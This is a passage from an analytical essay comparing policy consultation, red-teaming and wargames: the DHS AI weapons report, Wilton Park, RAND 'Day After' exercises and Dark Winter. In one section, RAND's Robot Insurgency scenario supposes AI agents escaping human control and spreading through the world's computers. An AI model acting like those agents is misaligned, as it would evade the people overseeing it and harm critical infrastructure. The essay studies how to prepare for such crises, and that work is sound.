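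Both can be right, since the warning was about the future and Callahan was talking about the present. In an interview for FedScoop's *DHS official*, she repeated a common comparison of ChatGPT to an undergraduate biology student on the user's shoulder, and said later models might be more like a graduate student. She said the hard part was applying the information in a laboratory, and thought AI might help people do that in three to five years. She gave no probability and defined no event, so nobody will be able to say in 2029 whether her forecast was right.

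The office's claims were better supported when it described gaps it could observe. AI companies tested for weapons risks in different ways. Callahan said some had hired chemists and biologists, others relied on their ordinary safety teams, and some asked the office to look at their work. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) also describes a gap in the oversight of cloud laboratories, which customers operate remotely and could use to develop weapon components unnoticed. The US also had no single law for overseeing AI research, and responsibility was spread across many agencies.

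Nuclear and radiological weapons got much less attention. Callahan said this was because the relevant chemistry and biology were already on the public internet and in the models, whereas nuclear research tends to be on closed networks. The Energy Department was preparing a separate, classified report on the nuclear side.

### Recommendations that a red team could have attacked

Michael Kaiser, a senior official in the office, told an audience in Washington that the first item in the report was about getting security, public health, scientific and agricultural specialists to agree on "the actual real level of risk", according to Nextgov's *Mitigating AI risks requires global cooperation, officials say*. The office was therefore proposing safeguards before its own experts had agreed on the size of the threat. Callahan argued that it is better to set standards early than to wait five years for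 the danger to become obvious. That argument is reasonable for cheap measures, but less so for expensive ones.

Many of the other proposals also called for developing common rules. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* lists criteria for keeping sensitive biological and chemical data out of public databases, thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses" from chatbots, and a standard framework for outsiders to test models before release. The office also wanted companies to check the identity of customers for high-risk tools and to have model testers with background checks or security clearances trained on specific weapons threats.

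Callahan's own interviews contain good objections to several of these proposals. On the data proposal, she acknowledged that models had already absorbed much of the public material on biology and that it would be "very hard" to protect what was already online. The exclusion rule could therefore do little about existing public information, and most of its benefit would have to come from data that is private or not yet published. She did recommend stricter checks on customers of subscription databases, which fits that narrower aim. A red team would have pressed for an answer on how much protection remained.

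The safe harbour was meant to encourage people in laboratories and sales offices to report anything suspicious, Callahan told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*. Someone who had accidentally created a new threat could report it without fear of civil or criminal prosecution. Callahan conceded that this protection "may need regulation", but said the office was not initially asking for new powers or regulations. Without such a rule, a chemist who reports her own mistake is relying on the goodwill of prosecutors who work for another department. Anyone drafting the rule would also have to decide whether to protect people who had been reckless. Doing so could excuse serious misconduct, but if they didn't, anyone unsure whether a prosecutor would call her reckless might keep quiet.

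The preference for voluntary measures is the weakest point. Callahan explained that Biden and Mayorkas had both said regulation tends to be reactive, so the office began with the safety promises that AI companies had made to the president in 2023. She compared this to online advertising in the early 2000s, when companies also regulated themselves. They meant well, but each interpreted the rules in its own way, and the result was a "race to the bottom". She concluded that AI developers needed clear common standards. But by her own account, the advertising scheme had also lacked real enforcement, and the report mainly offered to fix the standards. She did suggest that companies that broke their promises might face civil penalties under existing law, but this is much weaker than having an inspector who can stop a release.

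The DHS report also left a gap on open models. Callahan told Nover that they were not the report's focus, and that she cared more about what information a model contained than whether it was open. Gladstone, by contrast, had kept its unpopular proposal on open weights. Biden's order warned that people could remove the safeguards from such models, and it assigned that subject to the Commerce Department. This was a sensible way to divide the work, but it meant that DHS could recommend that developers build safeguards into their models without having to explain what would happen once somebody removed them.

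### Three days at Wilton Park

From 2 to 4 June 2025, weapons specialists and technologists met at Wilton Park, a British government conference centre in Sussex. Canada's foreign ministry was the partner for the meeting. Canada then held the presidency of the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction, a G7-led group of 31 members that pays for projects to reduce weapons threats.

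Wilton Park's report of the meeting, *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025), identifies participants only by type, as people from non-proliferation and counter-terrorism, technology companies and universities. The meeting covered 3D printing, quantum technology and synthetic biology as well as AI. Participants discussed how to build a lasting community of specialists across these fields, what it should try to achieve, and which practical projects the Global Partnership might fund. The aim was to produce recommendations for the partnership's members, and the report mentions no draft policy for participants to criticise.

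Participants suggested that the partnership should map the companies, universities and charities whose work relates to these weapons, and teach young inventors how others could misuse their products. It should also monitor new technology continuously and use what it learns in a common method for assessing risk. It could set problems for companies to solve, as NATO's DIANA programme does. Participants wanted to move from "trust but verify" to "verify then trust", meaning governments would check data, technologies and behaviour before assuming that anyone was complying.

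The meeting also produced a recommendation to use scenario exercises, "including red/blue teaming", which could bring the different professions together around questions such as how weapons and materials might spread over the next five to ten years. There is no sign that anyone spent the last afternoon attacking the recommendations from the first two days, though this would have been easy to do.

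The report records no disagreements, although the weapons inspectors, start-up founders and academics very likely had some over the three days, particularly on whether governments should demand proof before extending trust. The rapporteur, Christina McAllister, was writing a short summary of the main points, and Wilton Park says such reports reflect the rapporteur's personal interpretation. Wilton Park also calls itself a "discreet think-space", which may also help explain the omission, but a rapporteur can record a disagreement without naming anyone.

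Many of the recommendations list things the partnership "could" or "can" do, with no budget or deadline. The report twice calls the partnership "uniquely positioned" to act. That is a convenient conclusion for a meeting held with the partnership's own president, and an outsider would have asked why the existing agencies for nuclear and chemical weapons couldn't do some of the work. An AI policy specialist would also have caught the report's mistake in describing the AI safety institutes as "designed to compel companies to share information with government", since the British and American institutes had relied on voluntary agreements.

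### How consultation differs from red-teaming

| | Homeland Security, 2024 | Wilton Park, 2025 | Policy red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | The office's staff | A rapporteur, after the discussion | The sponsor's drafters, before the discussion |
| What experts provide | Information, opinions and comments on findings | Ideas for projects | Reasons the draft could fail |
| Who decides what to accept | The office and its superiors | The rapporteur for the report, member governments for the projects | The sponsor |
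| Printed dissent | None that press accounts mention | None | Each objection, if the organiser keeps a proper record |

The experts cannot simply reject the text in any of the three. A red team can tell a sponsor that a proposal is hopeless, and the sponsor can go ahead anyway. Other government departments often have more power than consultants or critics, because a minister or president may be unwilling to publish something that a major department opposes. Their comments carry this weight whether they offer sound advice or only protect the department's own authority.

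The tasks differ, and people answer the question they are asked. If DHS asks a biologist which kinds of data are sensitive, she will describe them. If DHS shows her the finished exclusion rule and asks how a determined person would get round it, she may point out that the same information is in thousands of old journal articles. She already knew this but had no reason to mention it when answering the first question.

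Consultation also lets the author decide which comments to keep. Each company or academic sees its own contribution and perhaps a late draft, while only the author sees everything. If six of them raise the same doubt separately, none will know that the other five agree. A red team that meets as a group can discover a shared doubt within minutes, and a written record makes it harder for the sponsor to forget.

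Consultation still has advantages over red-teaming. A red team working from the draft alone would probably not have discovered how differently AI companies were testing for weapons risks, which the office learned by asking each company. People who feel that an author listened to them may also be more willing to carry out the proposed measures, which matters a great deal when most of them are voluntary. A government with enough time would use consultation to write the draft and a red team to attack it, but DHS had only 180 days.

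### Hersman and Nelson's gap

By early 2026, Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson thought that the AI and weapons communities were still failing to share what they knew. Hersman used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, and Nelson works on biosecurity policy. Their paper, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026), begins with a 2023 visit to the White House complex by Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector. According to the paper, he brought a sealed container of test tubes holding ingredients for a pandemic and said that a chatbot had given him the recipe.

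They think the warning worked too well, because companies and their advisers now concentrate on one story, the "lone wolf virus terrorist", and give much less attention to states, organised terrorist groups, chemical weapons and improvised explosives. A test for one threat is a poor guide to another, since making a chemical weapon takes different technical steps from making a virus. A system focused on one threat may also miss early signs of another. For example, a person who asks an AI model about a chemical attack today could be practising for a biological one.

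Hersman and Nelson think the cause is that AI companies and governments each lack knowledge the other has. The companies don't have the classified intelligence on which groups are trying to do what. Governments don't fully understand what the models can do and can't see which users are behaving suspiciously. Hersman and Nelson want partnerships in which people from both sides hold security clearances and look at all of this together.

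The two consultations support part of this. DHS found that companies had "inconsistent access" to chemical and biological expertise, and Callahan said the companies wanted to do a good job but weren't sure how. The Wilton Park participants thought that smaller companies often did not realise how someone could misuse their products, and that efforts to deal with new technology had been "siloed". Government officials, a mixed international group and two independent specialists all described much the same gap over two years.

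DHS spoke to every major developer, and Wilton Park put technologists and weapons specialists in the same building for three days, so a lack of meetings can't be the main cause. The two sides seem to have met without exchanging secrets. Callahan wanted officials to turn their knowledge into unclassified tools that companies could use, which protects the secrets but also removes detail. The Wilton Park participants suggested that universities could assess what was needed, partly to avoid problems with classification. Hersman and Nelson instead propose giving cleared people from the companies access to classified information. DHS had recommended a modest version of this in 2024, threat training for vetted model testers, so the idea is less new than their call for innovation "beyond anything attempted before" suggests.

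Their complaint about pandemics applies more to the companies than to these two government efforts. Biden's order asked for a particular focus on biological weapons, but the DHS report also dealt with chemical weapons, and Wilton Park covered all four kinds of weapon and discussed drones. Improvised explosives are a fairer example, since neither consultation seems to have given them much attention.

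There is little evidence that other threats are being dangerously neglected. Hersman and Nelson observe that some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but give no details of equivalent tests for chemical or explosive attacks. Outsiders can't tell whether a company skipped those tests or kept the results private, which would be sensible because the results would show attackers where a model is most useful. This uncertainty supports their case for letting cleared officials see company data, but it doesn't show how large the gap in testing is. Casagrande's demonstration also doesn't settle how close a chatbot user was to a working weapon in 2023, because he was already an expert. Critics of biological-attack exercises say that imagined scenarios distort weapons policy, and the same complaint could be made about his box of test tubes beside the White House.

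### The office closes

The DHS recommendations were never binding. In June 2024 a DHS spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the office would look for ways to carry them out through existing government groups and White House efforts. Callahan said the following month that her team was working on an implementation plan, and that she expected the Commerce Department's new AI Safety Institute to do much of the work of getting the guidance to developers. President Trump then revoked the order that had commissioned the report. It is unclear how much of the plan anyone carried out. *CWMD 2025 Statistics*, DHS's summary of the office's work that year, counts 1,020 operations, engagements, trainings and exercises but does not mention AI. This is only weak evidence that little was done, since a page of statistics about training and detection might leave out policy work anyway.

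The White House budget of April 2026 listed a $40 million cut from reorganising the office, according to Alger's *New Trump Administration Budget Cuts $707M from CISA Funding* (2026). Congress passed most of the department's 2026 funding at the end of that month. By the middle of May the office no longer existed, and its staff, money and duties had moved to other parts of DHS, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026). A civil service coordinator replaced the assistant secretary who had led it.

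The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* shows about $138 million of 2026 funding under FEMA, the federal disaster agency, for three of the office's programmes, which cover biological support, the protection of cities, and training and exercises. None of them is an obvious place for advice on AI. In a report announced by his office, Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, has accused the administration of weakening or dismantling preparedness for weapons of mass destruction. He is a political opponent of the administration, and moving a programme to FEMA need not weaken it. But less than three months after Hersman and Nelson called for closer work between weapons specialists and AI companies, Congress funded a reorganisation that broke up the office that had interviewed every major developer on the subject.

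The AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could still write the testing standards that DHS wanted. Its staff can read the 24-page report, but unless somebody kept the notes, they can't look up which proposals the companies resisted or what other departments said when Callahan's team showed them the findings.

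## RAND's "Day After" exercises, from nuclear proliferation to advanced AI

By the time the Wilton Park participants recommended scenario exercises, the RAND Corporation had been using one such format for more than thirty years. In a "Day After" exercise, experts play the president's advisers in an invented crisis and its aftermath, then return to the present and recommend what the government should do now. RAND used the format in the early 1990s to study the spread of nuclear weapons and has recently revived it for advanced AI.

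### How the exercise works

*"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises that RAND ran for the US Air Force. Teams of 6 to 12 people played senior officials meeting just before a session of the National Security Council, where the president takes decisions on foreign and military policy. They started on "the day of" a sudden change in the nuclear situation, such as a hostile country threatening to use a weapon, and wrote a memo to the president on what to decide. The scenario then jumped to "the day after" somebody used a nuclear weapon, and they wrote another memo. Finally, they went back to "the day before", months or years ahead of the crisis, and wrote a memo on policies to make such a crisis less likely or less harmful.

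The return to the present makes this a test of policy as well as of crisis response. During the crisis, a team can only use the tools the government already has, and it may use them well without learning whether the government should have had different ones. Back in the present, the team can ask whether a proposed policy would have changed what just happened. If stricter export controls would not have kept the weapon from the attacker in the scenario, the team has a specific reason to doubt them. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) explains that the organisers want participants to draw up an agenda while the problems are still fresh. The method resembles a pre-mortem, except that participants play through a failure the organisers have written.

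The "Day After" format has two weaknesses as a red-teaming method. In the nuclear exercises, the teams wrote the memos themselves, and people who have just written a proposal are poorly placed to find its flaws. Also, no one replayed the crisis with the new policy in place, so the team's belief that it would have helped was never tested. An organiser could fix the first problem by handing out a draft policy at the end and asking which clauses would have made a difference.

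### A nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East

One of the four series showed how an exercise can expose a bad assumption. In Operation Desert Shield in 1990, the US moved a large force into Saudi Arabia before driving Iraq out of Kuwait. The "Greater Middle East" exercise examined whether the US could and would do something similar against a regional power with nuclear weapons. Because missile defences let some missiles through, such an opponent can threaten arriving troops or an ally's capital with only a few well-hidden mobile missiles.

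Most participants judged that plans modelled on Desert Shield would be seriously deficient. They preferred to keep fewer troops within missile range and to invest in missile defences and in conventional weapons that could destroy the missiles. They generally opposed emphasising nuclear strikes for that purpose. They did not need to estimate the probability of such a war to reach these conclusions, because the existing approach depended on moving troops in safely and the scenario made that impossible.

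Millot and colleagues do not report that the exercises changed any US policy. They offered the results to Air Force planners as an "early warning" of a coming national debate. Among participants, support grew steadily for the view that a large nuclear arsenal no longer gave the US a net security benefit. But the mix of participants also changed, so the shift may reflect who attended rather than people changing their minds. RAND staff and officers from Air Force headquarters made up 22% of participants in the series on the former Soviet arsenal and 53% in the one on Korea.

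The recommendations also went further than the participants' judgement. Millot and colleagues told the Air Force, which had paid for the study, that air power was "the natural choice" to lead operations against a nuclear-armed regional opponent. They may well be right, since aircraft can operate from beyond the range of the opponent's missiles. But showing that the old plan would fail does not show that an air-led plan would work, and they themselves wondered whether anyone could build a conventional force able to do the job.

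### What the 1995 exercise added

In 1995 RAND ran the format six times for the Defense Department, on attacks against the computer networks that run power grids, pipelines and banks. More than 170 people took part, starting with RAND researchers and working up to four-star officers and chief executives. In the scenario, Iran threatens Saudi Arabia and attacks networks there and in the US. Molander and colleagues say they deliberately chose threats from the "high end" of what they had found and combined them in one short crisis.

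As they played, participants almost always came to see the danger as more serious. Molander and colleagues had experienced the same change, which they attributed to discovering how many hard problems had no solution. Participants may have learned something true or reacted to half a day of concentrated bad news. RAND could have distinguished between these explanations by giving another group the same facts about network weaknesses without the simulated crisis.

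RAND also put a proposal of its own into the exercise, a "minimum essential information infrastructure", which meant protecting the smallest set of networks that the country needed to keep functioning. Participants found the idea very attractive but could not say how to achieve it. Molander and colleagues chose one remark to represent the consensus: "We don't know what it is, but we must have it." They recommended only a feasibility study, but the remark shows how easily a group that has just been through a simulated disaster will approve a remedy. A red team would have asked which networks were essential and who would pay to protect them.

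### The revival for artificial general intelligence

RAND now runs exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its Infinite Potential platform. AGI commonly means an AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human, though researchers dispute the definition. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the US government to rely mainly on policies made in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, and they want officials to have contingency plans ready.

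The new exercises are shorter than the old ones. They last two hours and need no preparation, so RAND can repeat them with many groups. Between 10 and 16 people usually play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who meet to advise the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Participants represent the interests of their assigned office but need not imitate anyone who has held it.

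Smith and colleagues describe two turns, both set during the crisis. In their Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times, a massive cyberattack hits the US and nobody knows who is behind it. About a week later in the story, players learn that the attack came from AI agents that have escaped human control and are spreading through the world's computer systems. Note-takers record what the players were trying to understand, which capabilities they wished they had, and which "playbooks", or ready-made response plans, they thought somebody should write. RAND's researchers then infer what the government could usefully prepare now.

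The researchers, rather than the players, therefore now handle much of the exercise's return to the present. This saves time, but it gives players less chance to check their proposals against present-day constraints. A former official who asks for a new monitoring unit during the crisis might, with another hour, remember that Congress refused to fund an earlier one and why.

Players in the Robot Insurgency games wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. They asked for a way to analyse AI models quickly, and many thought this would need help from AI companies, which have the talent. They also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread as far as the scenario supposed. This suggests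 that the money should go on preparation rather than better crisis management.

The scenario in Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, is called Two Moonshots. China announces a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within a year, and then an American company says that it has already got there and asks Washington for immediate support. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, reports that six runs produced calls for a credible way to verify such claims, better arrangements for dealing with AI companies, and faster analysis and action. (A further report, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, covers ten exercises about an AI-generated virus, a subject with a longer history of exercises behind it.)

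The same requests come up in different scenarios, which could mean that the gaps are real. But RAND's questions also encourage such requests. Note-takers listening for missing capabilities and unwritten playbooks will probably record a list of both. Unlike real cabinet members, the players do not have to pay for anything on the list or give up something else to get it.

### The Societal Warfare games

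RAND ran seven two-hour games of its Societal Warfare scenario between June 2025 and April 2026, and paid for the work from its own funds. *Infinite Potential* (2026), RAND's report on these games, lists former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers among the players, who again acted as members of the Principals Committee.

In the scenario, China runs a coordinated information campaign inside the US that exploits Americans' existing grievances about AI over lost jobs and safety. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Note-takers recorded the discussions on a standard template, and RAND compared the notes from all seven games to find recurring themes.

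The players had the most trouble working out what was happening. Protest, foreign influence, computer intrusion and physical attack were hard to tell apart, and players struggled to decide quickly enough who was responsible and how to respond. The usual diplomatic, economic and cyber measures looked inadequate against such a fast-moving campaign.

RAND also concluded that state and local officials might meet such a campaign first and have to respond without clear communication with federal agencies. It found that the US and its allies lacked joint ways to identify an attacker and respond. According to RAND, players found that hostile messages succeeded because recipients already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing.

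### Would the recommendations have helped?

RAND makes six recommendations based on these games. A good test of each is the old "day before" question of whether the crisis would have gone differently if the government had adopted the measure beforehand.

RAND's call for faster attribution passes most easily. RAND wants agencies to share information quickly and to have clear authority to deal with foreign influence campaigns, and the players struggled without these. But the Robot Insurgency games show the risk of moving too fast. Players there considered blaming China for attacks that turned out to be the work of AI agents. A committee that had quickly settled on China would have been wrong and might have retaliated. A new attribution unit would need to be accurate as well as fast, and free to tell the president when it does not know who is responsible.

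The recommendation on state governments is plausible but has less evidence behind it. RAND wants better coordination between federal and state authorities, with a designated lead for campaigns that cross jurisdictions. Everyone in the games played a federal official, and RAND's list of players mentions no one from a state government. Former federal officials may know from experience that communication with the states is poor. Checking this doesn't require another game. A lawyer can read the statutes, and someone can ask a few governors' offices whom they would call.

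For allies, RAND recommends joint attribution, export controls, more varied supply chains and dedicated institutions for joint responses. Joint attribution fits the crisis, although no player represented an ally reluctant to accuse its largest trading partner. Export controls might slow China's work on AI, but it is hard to see how they would have weakened a campaign that depended on the anger of Americans who had lost their jobs.

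RAND also wants the government to know more about AI development, supply chains and critical infrastructure, and to write playbooks for incidents. Knowing which sites are vulnerable would help protect them from attack. Knowing what AI companies are building would have helped much less in this scenario, though it would have been very valuable in Two Moonshots, where Washington had to judge a company's claim. So the recommendation may be sound, but much of its support comes from a different game.

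A more basic problem is that the exercise could not test RAND's proposals for new ways to respond against an opponent who wanted them to fail. RAND recommends "asymmetric" options, which target an opponent's weaknesses instead of answering in kind, along with clear escalation strategies and partnerships with AI developers and platforms before any crisis. The players' frustration with existing tools is a reason to look for new ones. But RAND had written the scenario in advance, so no player could learn how Beijing would react to an unexpected move. That would take a game with a live opponent. Millot and colleagues had considered such two-sided games and rejected them, partly because each game would take its own course and the results would be hard to compare.

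RAND's recommendations on public trust go furthest beyond what the games can support. RAND wants the government to make trust a national security priority through retraining for workers, AI literacy, stronger communities and credible safety commitments from AI companies. This depends on a claim about why propaganda works on the public. The players were pretending to be cabinet members, and they already knew from the scenario that the propaganda campaign fed on real grievances, so they were in part repeating its premise. There may be good reasons to retrain workers, but only a survey or a trial could show whether retraining makes people harder to provoke.

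### Few runs and no comparison group

Wargamers themselves have complained about weak evidence. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, examines "analytic" wargames, which are supposed to work like scientific experiments. It found that most games with that label had too few control runs, had not quantified the statistical significance of their results, and had not accounted for errors and biases. The article acknowledges that money is short and that human players are hard to control for, since their backgrounds differ and even their moods change from day to day. It adds that games push players towards action more strongly than real life does.

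Their own experiment, in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute, illustrates the difficulty. The models avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the experimenters told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear war followed. Earlier research had found near-universal nuclear use, and the new results suggested that the games' objectives, rather than the models' disposition, might be responsible. However, the set-up differed from one earlier study's in at least two ways, and with only a few runs of each version, the experimenters admit they do not know which change mattered.

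A short calculation shows how little a handful of games can establish. Suppose that a theme, such as slow attribution, comes up in every one of *n* games. The lowest underlying rate *p* at which this would still happen by luck one time in twenty is given by

*pⁿ* = 0.05

For seven games, *p* is about 0.65, so even if the theme appeared in all seven Societal Warfare games, it could still be absent from about a third of similar games. For the four Robot Insurgency games, *p* is about 0.47, so the theme might be absent from more than half of similar games. The calculation also understates the uncertainty, because it treats the groups as random samples from a larger population, but RAND chose its participants.

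More runs would narrow that range but would not correct other errors. The War on the Rocks article compares repeated runs of one AI model to repeatedly weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. Likewise, if RAND's writers overestimated how well a Chinese campaign would work, that mistake would affect every group of human players, even if there were a hundred.

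Defenders of the exercises can reply that the games are meant to explore problems, not to test hypotheses. The critics accept that exploratory games are useful and object to games presented as tests of hypotheses. Girven describes the goal of Infinite Potential as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues recommend games for problems where researchers do not yet know which factors matter or how they relate. On this view, a game that turns up an overlooked problem has succeeded, and other methods can establish how common or serious the problem is. The National Academies' *U.S. Air Force Strategic Deterrence Analytic Capabilities* (2014) took a similar view of methods for studying deterrence in general, describing them as aids to analysis and decision-making rather than products that a client can buy to get answers.

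Millot and colleagues decided against a questionnaire partly because percentages would have suggested more precision than they could claim. They said their findings had no statistical relevance and claimed only to have found the schools of thought that would dominate debate in Washington.

The reply is a good defence of using the exercises to find problems. If one group of experienced officials cannot work out who would be in charge, somebody should look up the answer, whether or not six other groups had the same trouble. But the reply does not defend advice on what to do. *What People Think Games Are About* (2025), a summary by the US defence research organisation CNA, mentions both exploring "the unknown unknowns" and producing "actionable recommendations", and a sponsor naturally wants both from the same exercise. Once RAND tells the government to spend money on retraining or new response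 options, it is claiming that those measures would work, and saying that the exercise was only exploratory is not an adequate defence of that claim.

Smith and colleagues seem to accept a version of this, saying that RAND must run individual scenarios enough times to identify trends before judging which policies are best. That may now be achievable. Girven counted 52 exercises across nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND now reports "hundreds" of simulations on its *"Day After" AGI Games* page.

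AI players could supply many more runs, as the War on the Rocks article proposes, since they can play hundreds of games in hours. But they have their own biases, and the article concedes that games between AI models reveal more about the models than about how people would fight a war. RAND wants to know what human officials would need, so it can't replace the human players with AI.

RAND could add a comparison group without changing the format much. Half of the groups would play the Societal Warfare scenario as it stands, and the other half would have a working attribution centre from the beginning, with realistic delays and error rates. RAND would randomly assign people to the two versions, then compare how long each group took to decide and how often it blamed the wrong party. If the groups with the centre were no quicker, or made more false accusations, that would be evidence against the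 recommendation.

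## Biological-attack exercises for senior leaders

Two exercises on biological attacks show how much policy advice can depend on the assumptions in a scenario. In Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise held in June 2001, the case for mass vaccination rested heavily on how many people each patient was assumed to infect. In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, ran an exercise at the Munich Security Conference about terrorists who had used AI to engineer a virus. A lot in that exercise depended on what the organisers assumed AI had done for the terrorists.

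### Dark Winter

In *Dark Winter* (2001), an exercise scripted by the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, twelve current and former senior officials played the National Security Council at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. The script covers three meetings over two weeks of a fictional December. At the first meeting, the players learned that smallpox, which no longer exists in nature, had appeared in Oklahoma and probably in two other states.

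The US had 12 million doses of vaccine. Players had to decide who should get them, how many to reserve for the armed forces, what to tell the public, and whether to keep sending troops to the Gulf, where Iraq was threatening Kuwait. One option was ring vaccination, vaccinating the contacts of each known patient and the people likely to treat them. It would leave 8.9 million doses. The most generous plan, which covered everyone in three affected cities and sent vaccine to every state, would leave 1.4 million. The players chose ring vaccination with a military reserve, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002).

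By the second meeting, six days later in the story, there were 2,000 cases and only 1.25 million doses of vaccine left. The players ordered a crash programme to make more and accepted an offer from Russia. By the third meeting, there were 16,000 cases in 25 states and no vaccine left, with new supplies at least four weeks away. A thousand people had died, 200 of them from the vaccine. The players now had to consider how far to restrict people's movements, and how certain they needed to be about the attacker before retaliating.

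O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, who organised the Dark Winter exercise, wanted to examine the problems that senior policymakers would face in a bioterrorist attack (*Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*, 2002). They drew seven lessons, which CIDRAP News summarised. Leaders did not know what such an attack would be like, and their decisions would depend on medical data and continuing advice from health experts. The shortage of vaccine severely limited their options. Hospitals could not cope with mass casualties, federal and state authorities would clash over their powers, and no response would work without the public's trust.

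Most of these lessons hold whether smallpox spreads quickly or slowly. Keating warned that governors would not let Washington turn their states into "leper colonies", and he would presumably have said the same in a smaller epidemic. The lesson about vaccine does depend on how fast the disease spreads, because a country needs more doses when more people catch it.

The script also caused much of the shortage at the second meeting. The players had chosen ring vaccination, but they then learned from the briefing that political pressure had forced a wider distribution, with a million doses for each of the three original states and half a million for each of 12 others. That accounts for 9 million of the 10.75 million doses used by then. In the final briefing, the estimate was 100 contacts per case, or 1.6 million people for 16,000 cases. The original stock would have covered all of them if anyone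 could have found them in time, but the briefing described this as "effectively impossible". Such political pressure is realistic, but it meant that the players watched the failure of a policy they had not chosen.

### Ten infections or three

The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten more, based on European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973. At the first meeting, however, the players read on a slide that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others and that modern conditions would encourage spread.

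Specialists at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a much lower number. In *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) assumed three, and considered even this well above the historical average. Fox News' *Smallpox Attack Exaggerated* reported the CDC researchers' finding that most outbreaks averaged fewer than two. The last person to catch smallpox naturally, in 1977, had face-to-face contact with 12 unvaccinated people, none of whom fell ill.

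The difference grows with each generation, meaning each round of people infected by the round before. If every patient infects *R* others and nothing slows the spread, one initial case leads to *R*ⁿ new cases in the *n*th generation after it. In the third generation, that is 10³ = 1,000 new cases if *R* is 10 and 3³ = 27 if *R* is 3.

Dark Winter began with 3,000 people infected in the attack. The table shows how many doses ring vaccination would need at each rate, based on those 3,000 infections and the organisers' figure of 100 contacts per case.

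| Generation | New cases at ten | Doses for contacts | New cases at three | Doses for contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected in the attack | 3,000 | 300,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| First after it | 30,000 | 3 million | 9,000 | 900,000 |
| Second | 300,000 | 30 million | 27,000 | 2.7 million |
| Third | 3 million | 300 million | 81,000 | 8.1 million |

At ten, the 12 million doses run out in the second generation, and by the third the patients have about as many contacts as the US has people. Ring vaccination has then become mass vaccination, only slower. At three, the whole column adds up to 12 million doses, which is the stock the players started with. (The sum ignores the military reserve and contacts that patients share, and it assumes that vaccinating people does nothing to slow the disease.)

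The rate also determines what share of infections a health service must prevent to bring an epidemic under control. An epidemic shrinks once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, so if each would otherwise infect *R* people, officials must prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of infections. That threshold is 90% when *R* is ten and 67% when *R* is three. A team tracing contacts in a frightened city might prevent two-thirds of infections, but it would be very unlikely to prevent nine-tenths.

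The briefing described mass immunisation as "preferred if adequate supply". The players heard that perhaps one person in 5,000 would have a serious and possibly lethal reaction to the vaccine, or about 60,000 people in a population of 300 million. The advice is sound if each smallpox case infects ten others, since the exercise's final projection was 3 million cases and 1 million deaths. If each case infects three others, the advice is doubtful. The same attack then leads to about 120,000 cases with no control at all, and far fewer if ring vaccination works, so the vaccine could injure more people than it saved.

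Meltzer and colleagues found that the assumed rate of transmission was the most important variable in their model. If each patient infected three others, the authorities could stop an outbreak by isolating a quarter of the remaining infectious patients each day and using vaccination to cut transmission by a third. An attack that infected 100 people would then cause about 4,200 cases and take a year to end. Kretzschmar, van den Hof and colleagues (2004), in *Ring Vaccination and Smallpox Control*, also concluded that ring vaccination could work if doctors diagnosed cases quickly, but the effort needed depended on the transmission rate, for which published estimates differ. Later modellers haven't fully settled whether ring or mass vaccination works better. *Smallpox outbreak scenarios and reactive intervention protocols* reviews one model that favoured ring vaccination and another in which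 mass vaccination did better under certain conditions.

### The organisers' defence

The organisers said they had based their assumptions on what was known about the disease but had not meant them as "definitive mathematical predictors or models", CIDRAP News reported. The slide comments called the projection of 3 million cases "highly speculative". The health experts in the scenario also told the players that they expected to contain the epidemic, and that 3 million was the worst case if no more vaccine arrived and broad containment failed. Retellings could easily lose that qualification. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002) says that the players "watched helplessly" as the disease spread.

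Some research also supports a high transmission rate at the start. In a model described in HealthDay's *Predicting a Potential Terrorist Threat*, the first patients might infect up to 12 people each, falling to six once the health authorities recognised the disease. At those rates, one case leads to 432 new cases in the third generation (12 × 6 × 6), which is much closer to 1,000 than to 27. A smallpox chapter from the National Academies says a deliberate release could spread widely before anyone identified it, but the outbreak would then probably resemble historical ones, in which smallpox passed mainly between close family members. Because patients are usually in bed by the time they are infectious, the chapter says a future epidemic is unlikely to "become explosive".

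A high transmission rate is therefore easier to defend for the first generation than for three in a row. The organisers' successors seem to have reached a similar view. In notes for a later smallpox exercise, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) assumed that each patient infected three people in the first generation and 0.25 in the second, which means the epidemic dies out.

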